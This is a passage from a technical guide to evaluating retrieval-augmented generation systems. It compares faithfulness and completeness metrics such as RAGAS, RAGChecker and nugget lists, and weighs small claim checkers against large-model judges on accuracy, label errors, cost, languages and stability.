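| Combined score under the rule of Katsis and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The two systems get the same combined score, even though System B answers twice as many questions that it should decline and System A declines to answer eight people it could have helped.

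The next step is to compute faithfulness only for the questions the system answered and to report how many there were, as *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) does. The score for a partial answer should exclude advice and any sentence that only admits a gap. For example, it should exclude "The documents don't mention parking" but include "The museum has no parking," which is a claim about the museum.

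Finally, report faithfulness beside correctness, at least for a sample of questions with known answers. The combination points to the likely repair:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the text | No repair needed | Correct the document, or stop the retriever from choosing it |
| Not supported by the text | Add a source, or decide that the model may use its own knowledge | Tighten the prompt, and check whether the retriever missed a document |

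## Measuring whether an answer is complete

A visitor asks when the museum opens and what students pay. The system answers, "The museum opens at 10:00 from Tuesday to Sunday." The retrieved text supports this one claim, so the answer gets a faithfulness score of 1.0, even though it leaves out the ticket price. The earlier museum answer gives both the opening time and the price, but scores only 0.6 because two of its five claims are unsupported.

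RAGAS divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims in the answer, so it doesn't count facts the answer leaves out. If every claim has a 5% chance of being unsupported, long and short answers both average 0.95. But leaving out the claims most likely to be unsupported raises the average, and a pass mark of 1.0 strongly favours short answers. With the same 5% risk, an answer with one claim passes 95% of the time and an answer with ten claims passes 60% of the time. A developer who tunes a prompt for faithfulness alone could end up with a system that gives people very little information.

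### Answer relevance in RAGAS

Among the original RAGAS metrics, answer relevance comes closest to measuring completeness. Es and colleagues designed it to give lower scores to answers that are incomplete or contain redundant information, whether or not they are true.

The metric works backwards from the answer. A language model receives the answer with the instruction "Generate a question for the given answer", and does this several times (three by default, according to Ragas' *Answer Relevance*). An embedding model then converts each generated question, and the real one, into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The score is the average cosine similarity between the generated questions and the real one:

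$$AR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{E_{g_i} \cdot E_o}{\lVert E_{g_i} \rVert \, \lVert E_o \rVert}$$

Here $E_o$ is the embedding of the real question, $E_{g_i}$ is the embedding of the $i$-th generated question, and $n$ is the number of generated questions. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. For questions it is usually between 0 and 1.

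For the visitor's question, the calculation might look like this, with invented similarities:

| Answer | Generated questions | Similarities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening time only | When does the museum open? What are the museum's opening hours? On which days is the museum open? | 0.86, 0.84, 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Opening time and student price | When does the museum open and what do students pay? What are the opening hours and the student price? When is the museum open and how much is a student ticket? | 0.97, 0.93, 0.95 | 0.95 |

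The incomplete answer scores lower because the visitor asked about both things. An early version of Ragas' *Answer Relevance* uses a similar example, in which the question is where France is and what its capital is, and the answer gives only the location.

The method fails when a question names one thing but the answer needs several facts. Suppose a visitor asks on which days entry is free, and there are three. An answer that gives only one would still lead the model to generate "When is entry free?", which is almost identical to the real question, so the score would be close to 1. The calculation doesn't use the retrieved text or a reference answer, so the other two days can't affect the score.

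Complete answers can also score well below 1. Muller, Loison and colleagues (2024), in *GroUSE*, give the example of a question about why the Pantheon's dome is so solid. The answer covers the concrete, the relieving arches and the outer wall. Human annotators considered all of it relevant, but RAGAS scored it 0.72. A low score therefore doesn't show whether an answer omits something, adds something unnecessary or is more detailed than the question.

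In the current library, the model that generates each question also flags whether the answer is noncommittal. NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, which reproduces the library's logic, sets the score to 0 if all the generated questions have this flag. "I don't know" therefore gets 0 even when the documents contain no answer, which is another reason to count refusals separately.

### Tests of answer relevance

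Es and colleagues tested answer relevance on the same 50 Wikipedia pages they had used to test faithfulness. ChatGPT wrote one ordinary answer to each question and another after being told to answer "in an incomplete manner". Two annotators chose the more relevant answer in each pair and agreed in about 90% of cases. RAGAS matched their choice 78% of the time. GPT-3.5 matched it 52% of the time when it scored each answer directly and 40% when it chose between the two. With only 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for RAGAS runs from about 65% to 87%.

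The researchers say agreement was lower than for faithfulness mainly because many of the answers differed only subtly. But the test probably favoured the metric, because one answer in every pair was deliberately incomplete. As in the faithfulness test, ChatGPT wrote the weaker answer without the Wikipedia page.

The metric did much worse on answers from working systems. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, collected 280 pairs of answers from eight RAG systems, with both answers in a pair responding to the same question. Two annotators rated which answer was more complete and by how much. The researchers then correlated these ratings with the differences between automatic scores:

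| Compared with an annotator's view of completeness | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| The other annotator | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RAGChecker recall | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| RAGAS answer similarity | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| RAGAS answer relevance | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| RAGAS faithfulness | 0.05 | 0.01 |

RAGChecker recall is the share of a reference answer's claims that the system's answer contains. Answer similarity compares the embeddings of the two answers. Both need a reference answer, and both did far better than answer relevance, whose Pearson correlation of 0.09 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Answer relevance compares the original question with questions generated from the answer. Working systems usually address the question, so two of their answers are likely to lead to similar generated questions, and so similar scores, even if one contains many more facts.

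The test may have favoured the scores that use a reference, because the annotators could read comments by GPT-4 that compared each answer with the reference.

Answer relevance is not much better as a measure of overall quality. Oro, Granata and colleagues, in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, found that its Spearman correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.15 to 0.48 for answers about books, films and Italian financial documents. Comparing the answer with a reference answer works better, but only if the judge model can make the comparison properly. RAGAS answer correctness, which compares the claims in the two answers, reached 0.67 to 0.79 on the books and films. On the financial documents, it reached 0.53 with GPT-4-turbo as the judge but only 0.05 with GPT-3.5-turbo.

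### Comparing the answer with the retrieved text

The third original RAGAS metric, context relevance, measures how much of the retrieved text is useful. A language model extracts the sentences that could help to answer the question, and the score is the number of extracted sentences divided by the total number in the text. In the museum text, every sentence except the one about wheelchairs helps with the visitor's question, so two of the three count and the score is 2/3, or 0.67.

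In Es and colleagues' test, annotators chose the more focused of two texts, one of which usually contained extra sentences from related Wikipedia pages. RAGAS agreed with them 70% of the time, the lowest rate among its three metrics. GPT-3.5 often had trouble picking out the important sentences, especially in long texts.

Context relevance detects unnecessary text but not missing information. If the retriever returned only the sentence about opening hours, the score would rise to 1.0, even though the system could no longer answer the question about the price.

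Friel, Belyi and Sanyal (2024), in *RAGBench*, a collection of 100,000 labelled RAG examples, define a completeness score that doesn't need a reference answer:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{length of the relevant text that the answer uses}}{\text{length of all the relevant text}}$$

RAGBench measures the length of relevant and used text in sentences, so a person or a model has to label which sentences are relevant to the question and which ones the answer uses. RAGBench used GPT-4 for this and checked its labels on 40 examples about a car manual. The labels were 94% accurate for the text used but only 78% accurate for the relevant text. Errors in the relevance labels matter more here, because a complete answer should cover the relevant text.

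Counting whole sentences can also hide an omission. "Tickets cost 12 euros; students pay 8 euros" is one sentence, so an answer that gives only the full price would count as using all of it.

### Comparing with a reference answer

If someone has written a complete reference answer in advance, an evaluator can check the retriever and the answering model separately.

Ragas' *Context Recall* defines its metric as the share of the reference answer's claims that the retrieved text supports. The metric evaluates the retriever, so the system's answer doesn't affect the score. The documentation's example shows how a judge can overlook missing information. The reference places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and the retrieved text is "Paris is the capital of France." The documentation gives a score of 1.0, but it should be 0 because the text doesn't mention the tower. The judge presumably used its own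 knowledge.

RAGChecker calls the same ratio claim recall, and adds two others that involve the answer:

| Score | Reference claims counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Claim recall | Those in the retrieved text | All reference claims |
| Context utilisation | Those in both the retrieved text and the answer | Reference claims in the retrieved text |
| Recall | Those in the answer | All reference claims |

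Low claim recall means that the retriever missed something. Low context utilisation means that the answering model had the information but left it out.

In 2024 Ru and colleagues calculated these scores for eight systems on 4,162 questions from ten fields. The systems' average faithfulness ranged from 88% to 96%, but their recall was only 44% to 53%. GPT-4 with the better of the two retrievers had the highest recall. In that system, the retrieved text contained 83.5% of the reference claims, and GPT-4 used 60.4% of those. For every 100 reference claims, the retriever missed about 17, and GPT-4 left out roughly 33 that were in its prompt.

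These models are now old, and the low recall probably exaggerates how much readers were missing. For many questions, GPT-4 had expanded a short human answer into a long reference, which may include details that nobody needed. But the results show that a system can be highly faithful and still omit half of what the evaluators expected.

### Lists of required facts

One way to avoid counting minor details is to list the facts that a good answer should contain. TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organised by NIST, has used such lists since 2003. It calls each fact a "nugget", which an assessor can mark as present or absent. A nugget is "vital" if a good answer must include it and "okay" if it is useful but not essential.

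Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated the method with GPT-4o for TREC's 2024 RAG competition:

1. GPT-4o reads the relevant documents in turn and updates a list of up to 30 facts of no more than 12 words each.
2. It labels each fact vital or okay, and the program keeps the 20 most important.
3. For each system's answer, it marks every fact as supported, partially supported or not supported.

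The main score is the share of "vital" facts that the answer fully supports. A second score also includes the "okay" facts. Partial support earns no credit in either score.

The researchers used Kendall's correlation to compare automatic and human rankings of 45 sets of answers from competing teams. For 36 questions, human assessors edited lists of facts drafted by GPT-4o and matched the facts to the answers by hand. The correlation on the main score was 0.887, so the two rankings put about 94% of pairs of answer sets in the same order. For another 20 questions, assessors wrote the lists from scratch, and the correlation was 0.727, or about 86% of pairs in the same order.

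Agreement on single questions was much weaker, averaging 0.490 on the 36 questions with edited lists. When GPT-4o matched facts from the human-edited lists instead of its own, the average rose to 0.662. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the fully automatic method is good enough to rank systems but not to diagnose individual answers. Writing a list by hand took about 2.5 hours per question and editing a draft took about one hour, so a sensible compromise is for people to edit the list and a model to match the facts.

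Scores also depend on who does the matching. Using the same edited lists, people marked 35.6% of the facts as fully supported, while GPT-4o marked 27.2%, because it chose "partially supported" much more often. An answer that a model scores at 0.5 for completeness may therefore get a higher score from a person.

### One question, two completeness scores

Suppose a museum employee lists four facts for the question about opening times and student prices. Three are "vital": the museum opens at 10:00 from Tuesday to Sunday, students pay 8 euros, and they must show a student card. The fourth, that the last entry is at 17:00, is "okay". The retrieved text contains only the first two.

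The table shows the scores for three answers. The first gives the opening time, the second adds the price, and the third also mentions the student card, a detail from the model's training.

| | Time | Time and price | Time, price and card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| RAGBench completeness | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Vital facts included | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| All listed facts included | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

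The second answer gets full marks on RAGBench's score, but a student who relies on that answer could arrive without a card and have to pay 12 euros. The list of facts reveals the omission because it includes a fact the retriever missed. The third answer is the most useful to the student but also the least faithful.

No method can find a missing fact that neither the retrieved text nor the reference contains. If the museum began requiring students to book online last week and that rule isn't on the employee's list, the third answer still includes every vital fact on the list. Asking a judge model what else the answer should have covered doesn't solve the problem, because the model's training then serves as the reference and may also be out of date.

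Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, point out that human-written references are never exhaustive. The list should therefore come from a wider search of the documents, or from someone who knows the subject, not just from the passages the system retrieved.

### Brabant's test on French business questions

In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, Brabant (2026) tested metrics from four libraries (Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik) on a system under development at the telecoms company Orange. Employees wrote 96 questions in French about the company's business documents, including 15 that the documents couldn't answer. GPT-3.5 answered each question from five retrieved passages. Two evaluators rated the answers from 1 to 5, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.85.

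The four faithfulness and hallucination metrics correlated only weakly with the average human rating, which is unsurprising because a faithful answer can still be wrong or incomplete. RAGChecker's metrics correlated very strongly, especially recall. METEOR, a much older metric that matches words with a reference, also did surprisingly well.

The ratings measured overall quality, not completeness alone. A factual answer that lacked useful information got a 4, while an incorrect one got a 2. RAGChecker's recall may have done well partly because a wrong answer usually also lacks the claims in the reference answer.

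RAGChecker's claim recall correlated with the ratings at nearly 0.7, even though its calculation doesn't use the answer. Brabant doubts that good retrieval alone could explain this and suggests that the metric partly reflects how easy each question is. Easy questions tend to get good answers, so a metric that measured only difficulty would correlate with the ratings but be useless for choosing between systems, because it would give them all the same score.

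Because Brabant tested only one system, the data can't separate the quality of an answer from the difficulty of its question. Comparing answers from at least two systems question by question avoids this problem. Ru and colleagues did this with 280 pairs, and recall still had a correlation of 0.61 with judgements of completeness, compared with 0.05 for faithfulness. Question difficulty alone is therefore unlikely to explain the strong result for recall.

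Recall doesn't always correlate with overall quality. When Martin and colleagues compared articles that models had written from videos, a similar coverage score had an average Kendall correlation of 0.67 with people's overall ratings on one dataset and −0.20 on another. People also rated these articles on qualities such as coherence and fluency, which coverage doesn't measure.

### Whether judges notice omissions

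A judge can also score completeness directly if prompted to. Muller and colleagues built GroUSE to test whether judges score clear cases correctly. Its 144 tests consist of nine questions, each with 16 variations of the documents and answer.

Three of the variations involve omissions. In one, the answer gives most of the relevant information but leaves some out, and the judge must score its completeness below 5 out of 5. In the other two, the answer wrongly claims that the documents contain no answer, and the judge must give it a 1. Another variation tests whether the judge still gives a 5 to a concise answer that covers all the key points.

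| Judge | Completeness tests passed |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 89% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 77% |
| Llama 3 70B | 64% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 61% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 25% |

These figures cover all 144 tests, of which only 27 contain an omission, so they don't show how often each judge misses one. A judge can also fail by marking down a complete answer, or by scoring completeness when the documents contain no answer.

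Prometheus 2 is a version of Mixtral trained to evaluate text. On a separate set of answers, its completeness scores had a correlation of 0.62 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.43 for Mixtral's, yet it passed far fewer of the tests. A judge can rank answers in much the same order as GPT-4 and still give the wrong mark to an obviously incomplete one. All these judges date from 2024 or earlier. Current ones should do better, and a few tests of this kind are an easy way to check.

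### Excluding evasive answers

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of benchmarks from Google. One of them, FACTS Grounding, uses a simpler safeguard against answers that say too little. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, first decide whether the supplied document supports everything in an answer, and then whether the answer sufficiently addresses the request. An answer that fails the second check is "ineligible" and counts as inaccurate, even if the document fully supports it.

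In one example, the user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue," is faithful to the financial report but ineligible because it gives no reasons.

The eligibility check removes the most obvious way to get a high faithfulness score without helping the user. But its result is only a yes or no, so an answer that gives three of the report's five reasons might pass. The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with people's on 320 answers, but they compared only verdicts on whether the document supported the answer, not verdicts on eligibility.

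The same set includes an image benchmark that measures omissions in more detail. Human annotators list the essential facts for each question, and a judge checks how many of them the answer contains. The judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with human scores. A separate check looks for contradictions. In 2025, Gemini 3 Pro passed the coverage check on 68.4% of questions and avoided contradictions on 57.3%, compared with 59.9% and 64.7% for GPT-5. Their overall accuracy, which requires an answer to pass both checks, was almost the same, at 46.1% and 44.1%.

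## Choosing a small checker or a large language model as judge

In 2024, MiniCheck came within a percentage point of GPT-4 on average accuracy, and cheap checkers are still close in accuracy to leading language models. But the two make different mistakes, and the language models cost far more.

### Accuracy

In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef gave the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and to TypeSafe's decision model Jev. The false-alarm rates below follow from their other figures:

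| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, averaged over 11 datasets | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Detection rate, all claims pooled | 76.8% | 85.9% |
| False-alarm rate, all claims pooled | 18.2% | 26.6% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.05 | $8.93 |

The difference in balanced accuracy between GPT-6 Astra and Jev is well within chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.6 points in GPT-6 Astra's favour to 4.5 points in Jev's. GPT-6 Astra caught nine more of every 100 unsupported claims than Jev did, a difference too large to put down to chance, but it also wrongly flagged about eight more of every 100 supported claims. A higher reasoning setting raised GPT-6 Astra's balanced accuracy only slightly, to 74.1%.

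Jev returns a probability, so a user who wants to catch more errors can raise the threshold and accept more false alarms. GPT-6 Astra gives only a verdict, because OpenAI doesn't supply the probabilities behind it.

Do Rosario and Atef work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells claim verification and buys from both vendors. They also ran MiniCheck's Flan-T5 version but excluded it because it scored so poorly that they couldn't rule out a fault in their own set-up. TypeSafe doesn't publish Jev's size, so strictly speaking, the test compares a cheap model with an expensive one.

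Large models have a clearer lead in older results on summaries. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, averaged balanced accuracy over four sets of summaries. GPT-4o reached 77.4% with its best prompt, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B reached 73.5%. GPT-4o scored only 73.0% with the RAGAS prompt, so the choice of prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model.

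### Errors in the benchmark labels

All these scores assume that the human labels are right. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues tested that assumption on 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. About half had the label "supported". The researchers had already removed claims that nobody could check without more context, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." They then looked for bad labels in four steps:

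1. Four language models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every example and explained their verdicts.
2. The researchers kept the 40% of examples on which at least one model disagreed with the human label.
3. GPT-4o-mini checked the models' explanations for completeness, logic and faithfulness. This left 344 examples whose explanations passed all three checks.
4. Two of the researchers read each of these examples and decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether the case was debatable.

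The two readers at first agreed on 52.4% of the 344 cases. After a second round, they had found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the 1,749 examples) and 159 ambiguous cases (9.1%). In the other 68 cases, the model was wrong. One ambiguous claim mentions the "Red Devils" where the article has "United". A football fan would know that both mean Manchester United, but other readers might not.

The researchers corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous cases and scored the checkers again. They used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels:

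| Checker | Original labels | Rank | Corrected labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, reasoning version | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning version | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.9 | 6 | 81.2 | 6 |

The clean-up raised MiniCheck's score by 7.8 points and o1's by 12.7. It left 1,590 examples, so each score has a margin of error of about two points, and third and fifth place are hard to tell apart. The 4.2-point gap between MiniCheck and o1 is stronger evidence of a real difference.

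Four language models chose which labels people would review, so a wrong label was not looked at again if all four agreed with it. As a safeguard, people made every final decision, and Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking so that no ranked model could benefit from corrections it had prompted.

This deals with only part of the problem. OpenAI made o1 and two of the four selecting models, and related models tend to make similar mistakes. The readers also saw a model's explanation, which may have swayed them.

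Removing ambiguous cases probably favoured large models too. A case could be removed only if at least one of the four models had disagreed with its label, so equally debatable cases stayed in when all four agreed with it. Under the original labels, o1 scored 9.4 on the removed cases and MiniCheck scored 30.9. This selection method makes low scores likely, although Seo and colleagues find it odd that strong models did so badly. Some of MiniCheck's fall may therefore come from the method. To find out how much, people would have to relabel a random sample without seeing any model's verdict.

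Faulty or debatable labels may partly explain why checkers scored especially poorly on two datasets. Cleaning the labels reduced the number of examples marked unsupported from 47 to 21 in the AggreFact-CNN sample and from 50 to 29 in the ExpertQA sample. The researchers warn against applying their overall error rate to the full benchmarks, because they had filtered and balanced the sample first.

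### Worked examples in the prompt

Most comparisons prompt a large model with only an instruction. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, 11 of the 12 language models improved. The score rose from 85.4 to 88.7 for o1, from 83.3 to 87.3 for GPT-4o, and from 67.2 to 73.9 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The examples came from separate data, so they didn't reveal any test answers. With four other sets of nine examples, GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4, so the choice of examples doesn't seem to matter much.

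The examples seem to have made the models stricter. Without them, GPT-4o accepted 83% to 91% of the claims in the four main categories of ambiguity, compared with 56% to 67% when given examples. The examples also lengthen the prompt, which makes every call more expensive unless the provider discounts repeated text. MiniCheck takes only a document and a claim, so it would need retraining to learn from new examples.

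Tamber and colleagues developed FaithJudge, which gives the judge human-annotated errors from other answers based on the same source. They tested it on FaithBench, which has ten summaries of each article. To judge one summary, the model also receives the other nine, with the annotators' notes on which words are wrong and why. With o3-mini as the judge, the notes raised balanced accuracy from 68.8% to 84.0%. With the notes, o3-mini detected 81% of the summaries with unwanted errors and wrongly flagged 13% of the consistent ones.

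These figures leave out summaries that annotators labelled benign or questionable, so they aren't comparable with the 62.3% that Bao and colleagues reported for RAGAS. FaithJudge also improved results on RAGTruth, from 81.6% to 85.4% on question answering and from 75.1% to 85.1% on the Yelp texts.

Most of the researchers worked for Vectara, which makes the HHEM checker and runs a public leaderboard based on FaithJudge. Their paper reports weaknesses in HHEM, which makes the comparison more credible. But FaithJudge had notes that the other methods lacked. Different models may well make the same mistake about the same article, and then the notes almost give the judge the answer.

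FaithJudge therefore suits a fixed test set that a developer runs after every change to the answering model. It can't help with new questions from users, because nobody has annotated answers to them. It is also less useful after a change to the retriever, since the old annotations may refer to passages that are no longer retrieved.

### Claims that need several facts

LLM-AggreFact contains few claims that depend on distant pieces of evidence. Seo and colleagues added two harder collections. Hover has claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and CoverBench has claims about complex material such as financial tables. The macro F1 scores below use the corrected labels, and both o1 and Llama had the nine worked examples:

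| Checker | LLM-AggreFact datasets | Hover | CoverBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 82.0 | 74.9 | 59.3 |
| 8-billion-parameter model trained on ANLI | 80.8 | 75.6 | 58.5 |
| Same model, also trained on multi-hop claims (ClearCheck) | 81.1 | 81.0 | 66.0 |

MiniCheck was only 3 points behind o1 on the LLM-AggreFact datasets, but 10 points behind on Hover and 16 on CoverBench. The gap on Hover was also about 10 points under the original labels, so the relabelling didn't create it.

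To train ClearCheck, the researchers generated 25,200 multi-hop examples. A language model took a fact from one Wikipedia page, wrote a question about it and answered the question from another page. For instance, one page might say that computers execute programs, and another define a program. After several rounds, the model wrote a claim that needed all the pages to support it. To make unsupported examples, the researchers removed some of the pages or changed a detail in the claim.

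This training raised the score by about 5 points on Hover and 7.5 on CoverBench, which suggests that the small checker's weakness came partly from its training data. Size or general ability probably matters too, because ClearCheck still scored 9 points below o1 on CoverBench.

### Cost and speed

In 2024 the researchers behind *MiniCheck* calculated the cost of checking the 13,000 claims in their test set. MiniCheck's Flan-T5 version cost $0.24, based on $0.80 an hour for a graphics processor (GPU), and GPT-4 cost $107. The table adds estimates at 2026 prices:

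| Checker | Prices from | Cost of 13,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 2024 | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | $107 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | $165 |
| Jev | September 2026 | $0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | April 2026 | $1.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | $27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | $55 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $116 |

The figures for Jev and GPT-6 Astra are Do Rosario and Atef's cost per 1,000 claims multiplied by 13. The estimate for the April prices uses the list prices in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) and assumes 843 input tokens per claim, the average for GPT-6 Astra. It ignores the cost of the short verdicts and differences between the models' tokenizers.

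Checking claims with one of the most expensive models costs about as much as it did in 2024, but many cheaper models are now available. Running MiniCheck cost $0.24 for 18 minutes of GPU time, so the same run would still cost under 50 cents if the hourly price doubled.

Running a checker on one's own GPU isn't always the cheapest option. In the 2024 test, an NLI model with 11 billion parameters cost $7.39, more than Jev or GPT-4o-mini would cost now. The calculation also assumes the GPU is always busy. At $0.80 an hour, renting a GPU for a month costs about $584, enough to check 65,000 claims with GPT-6 Astra or 12 million with Jev.

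The cost of RAGAS depends on the number of answers as well as the number of claims. Its judge reads the retrieved text once for all the statements in an answer, which saves money on long answers. But a language model also has to split each answer into statements and write a reason for each verdict. Figures from do Rosario and Atef imply a price of about $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so a 40-token reason for each verdict would add about $2 per 1,000 claims.

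Published figures on speed are harder to compare. MiniCheck's 18 minutes works out at about 12 claims a second in bulk processing. Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald (2026), in *RAGVUE*, measured an average of 18 seconds per question for RAGAS, but that covered several metrics. An 18-second delay doesn't matter in an overnight test, but it is too long when the check must finish before the user sees the answer.

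Some systems try to save money by sending only uncertain claims to the expensive model. When Do Rosario and Atef sent GPT-6 Astra the 30% of claims about which Jev was least confident, balanced accuracy was 74.1% and the cost was $2.92 per 1,000 claims, a third of GPT-6 Astra's price. The detection rate was 80.8%, between those of the two models. Sending a similar share of claims at random gave nearly the same accuracy, so Jev's confidence was not much use for choosing which claims to send. Compared with Jev alone, the combination cost 61 times as much for a gain of 0.8 points, which could easily be chance.

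*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern for grading answers against a list of criteria. Using a combination of models to match the best language model's accuracy usually cut the cost by more than half, but the combinations did little to raise accuracy further.

Agreement between two cheap models may be a better signal. In the test by Hobbs and Hinson, two decision models were both confident that a claim was supported in 20% of cases, and they were right in 98.7% of those. A developer could reasonably skip the expensive model for such claims.

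### Explanations

MiniCheck returns a number, while a large model can also write a reason that a person can check. Some small models now do this too. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trains a compact checker to write a few reasoning steps before its "yes" or "no". The checker in *InFi-Check* also gives its evidence and suggests a correction. ClearCheck scored 83.8 both with and without written reasoning, so its reasoning is useful to a reader but didn't make its verdicts more accurate.

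A convincing explanation can still be wrong. Seo and colleagues reviewed 344 explanations that had all passed three automatic checks, and found that the model had made a mistake in 68 cases. In nearly half of those, it had missed a detail of the claim.

If people read explanations only for flagged claims, a cheap checker can screen all the claims and a large model can explain the ones it flags. If the checker flags 10% of a million claims, generating a 40-token explanation for each flagged claim with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $1,100, compared with $10,900 for all the claims. The large model could also correct some false alarms, but it couldn't catch errors the checker missed because it would receive only the flagged claims.

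### Languages other than English

MiniCheck's training data is entirely in English. In 2024 its researchers knew of no human-labelled data for testing it on model-written text in other languages. *MEMERAG* (2025) now provides questions and answers in five languages, and expert native speakers labelled the answers for faithfulness.

*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) compares three models on MEMERAG and on METAL, another multilingual collection with hallucination labels:

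| | Jev | Qwen | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy on MEMERAG | 69.0% | 74.1% | 73.5% |
| Balanced accuracy on METAL | 85.9% | 84.9% | 79.2% |
| Cost per 1,000 MEMERAG examples | $0.08 | $1.24 | $5.01 |

Jev was about 5 points behind on MEMERAG but slightly ahead on METAL, and the most expensive model didn't come first on either. Much of the gap on MEMERAG may come from Jev's threshold, because its AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.81, against 0.82 for Qwen. Choosing the threshold on labelled examples in the right language might therefore close most of the gap.

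*Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) compares an NLI-based method with an LLM judge modelled on RAGAS. The two methods accepted mostly the same statements, with an overlap (F1) of 0.84 in English and 0.82 in Arabic. The Arabic result is encouraging for NLI models outside English, but both methods could be wrong where they agree. There seems to be no published test of MiniCheck itself on MEMERAG.

### Stability

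An LLM judge can give different scores to the same answer. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o-mini scored 200 examples from each task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These intervals are narrow enough to separate good systems from bad ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between adjacent systems in the ranking.

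Decision models also vary between runs. Two runs of Jev on the same 495 claims gave different verdicts on seven of them, and their balanced accuracies differed by 0.8 points, which is more than the gap between Jev and GPT-6 Astra.

A downloaded checker stays the same until its owner replaces it, but a provider may change or retire a hosted model. Hobbs and Hinson warn that they may be unable to repeat their own test if that happens. Specifying a dated version prevents silent changes, but it doesn't help once the provider withdraws that version.

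A new judge can also change the conclusions, as when Mohammadi's switch to Sonnet 5.5 removed the gap between his two models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends that developers keep a fixed set of examples from their own field and run a new judge on them before relying on it. If the new judge can't separate good answers from bad ones, developers shouldn't use it. If it ranks the examples differently, they need to rescore the old answers. A numerical adjustment is enough only if all the scores have moved up or down together.

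A judge's rank on one benchmark is also a poor guide to its rank on another. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on three benchmarks in which the judge picks the better of two responses. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on one and 20th on another, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top four on all three. Some of the movement comes from close scores, since all the judges' kappa scores on the first benchmark were within 13.5 points of each other. These tasks aren't faithfulness checks, but *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) reports a similar result for citations. None of its eight judges was best at both deciding whether a source was relevant and deciding whether it supported the claim.

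A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. In Norman and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always gave the same verdict when it judged a pair of responses again, but it favoured one position by 12.5 percentage points, whichever response was there. RAGAS faithfulness doesn't compare answers in pairs, so it avoids this bias, but a judge can still consistently accept a certain kind of unsupported claim.

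RAGVUE includes a measure of how far judges agree. It scores the same answer with several models and temperature settings (temperature controls how much a model's output varies), then calculates

$$\text{calibration} = 1 - (\max_i s_i - \min_i s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the score from the $i$-th judge. If three judges give the museum answer 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the calibration is 0.6, which is a good reason for a person to read the answer. If all three overlook the change from "most galleries" to "all galleries", each gives 0.8 and the calibration is a perfect 1. Murugaraj and colleagues make the same point, that agreement shows stability and not correctness. Adding a judge can only lower the number or leave it unchanged, so comparisons need the same set of judges.

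### Which to try first

The costs in this table are calculated from the prices of GPT-6 Astra and Jev. Claims are "simple" if one passage is enough to check them, and "hard" if checking them requires several passages, a table or a calculation.

| Claims per month | Difficulty | Explanations | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
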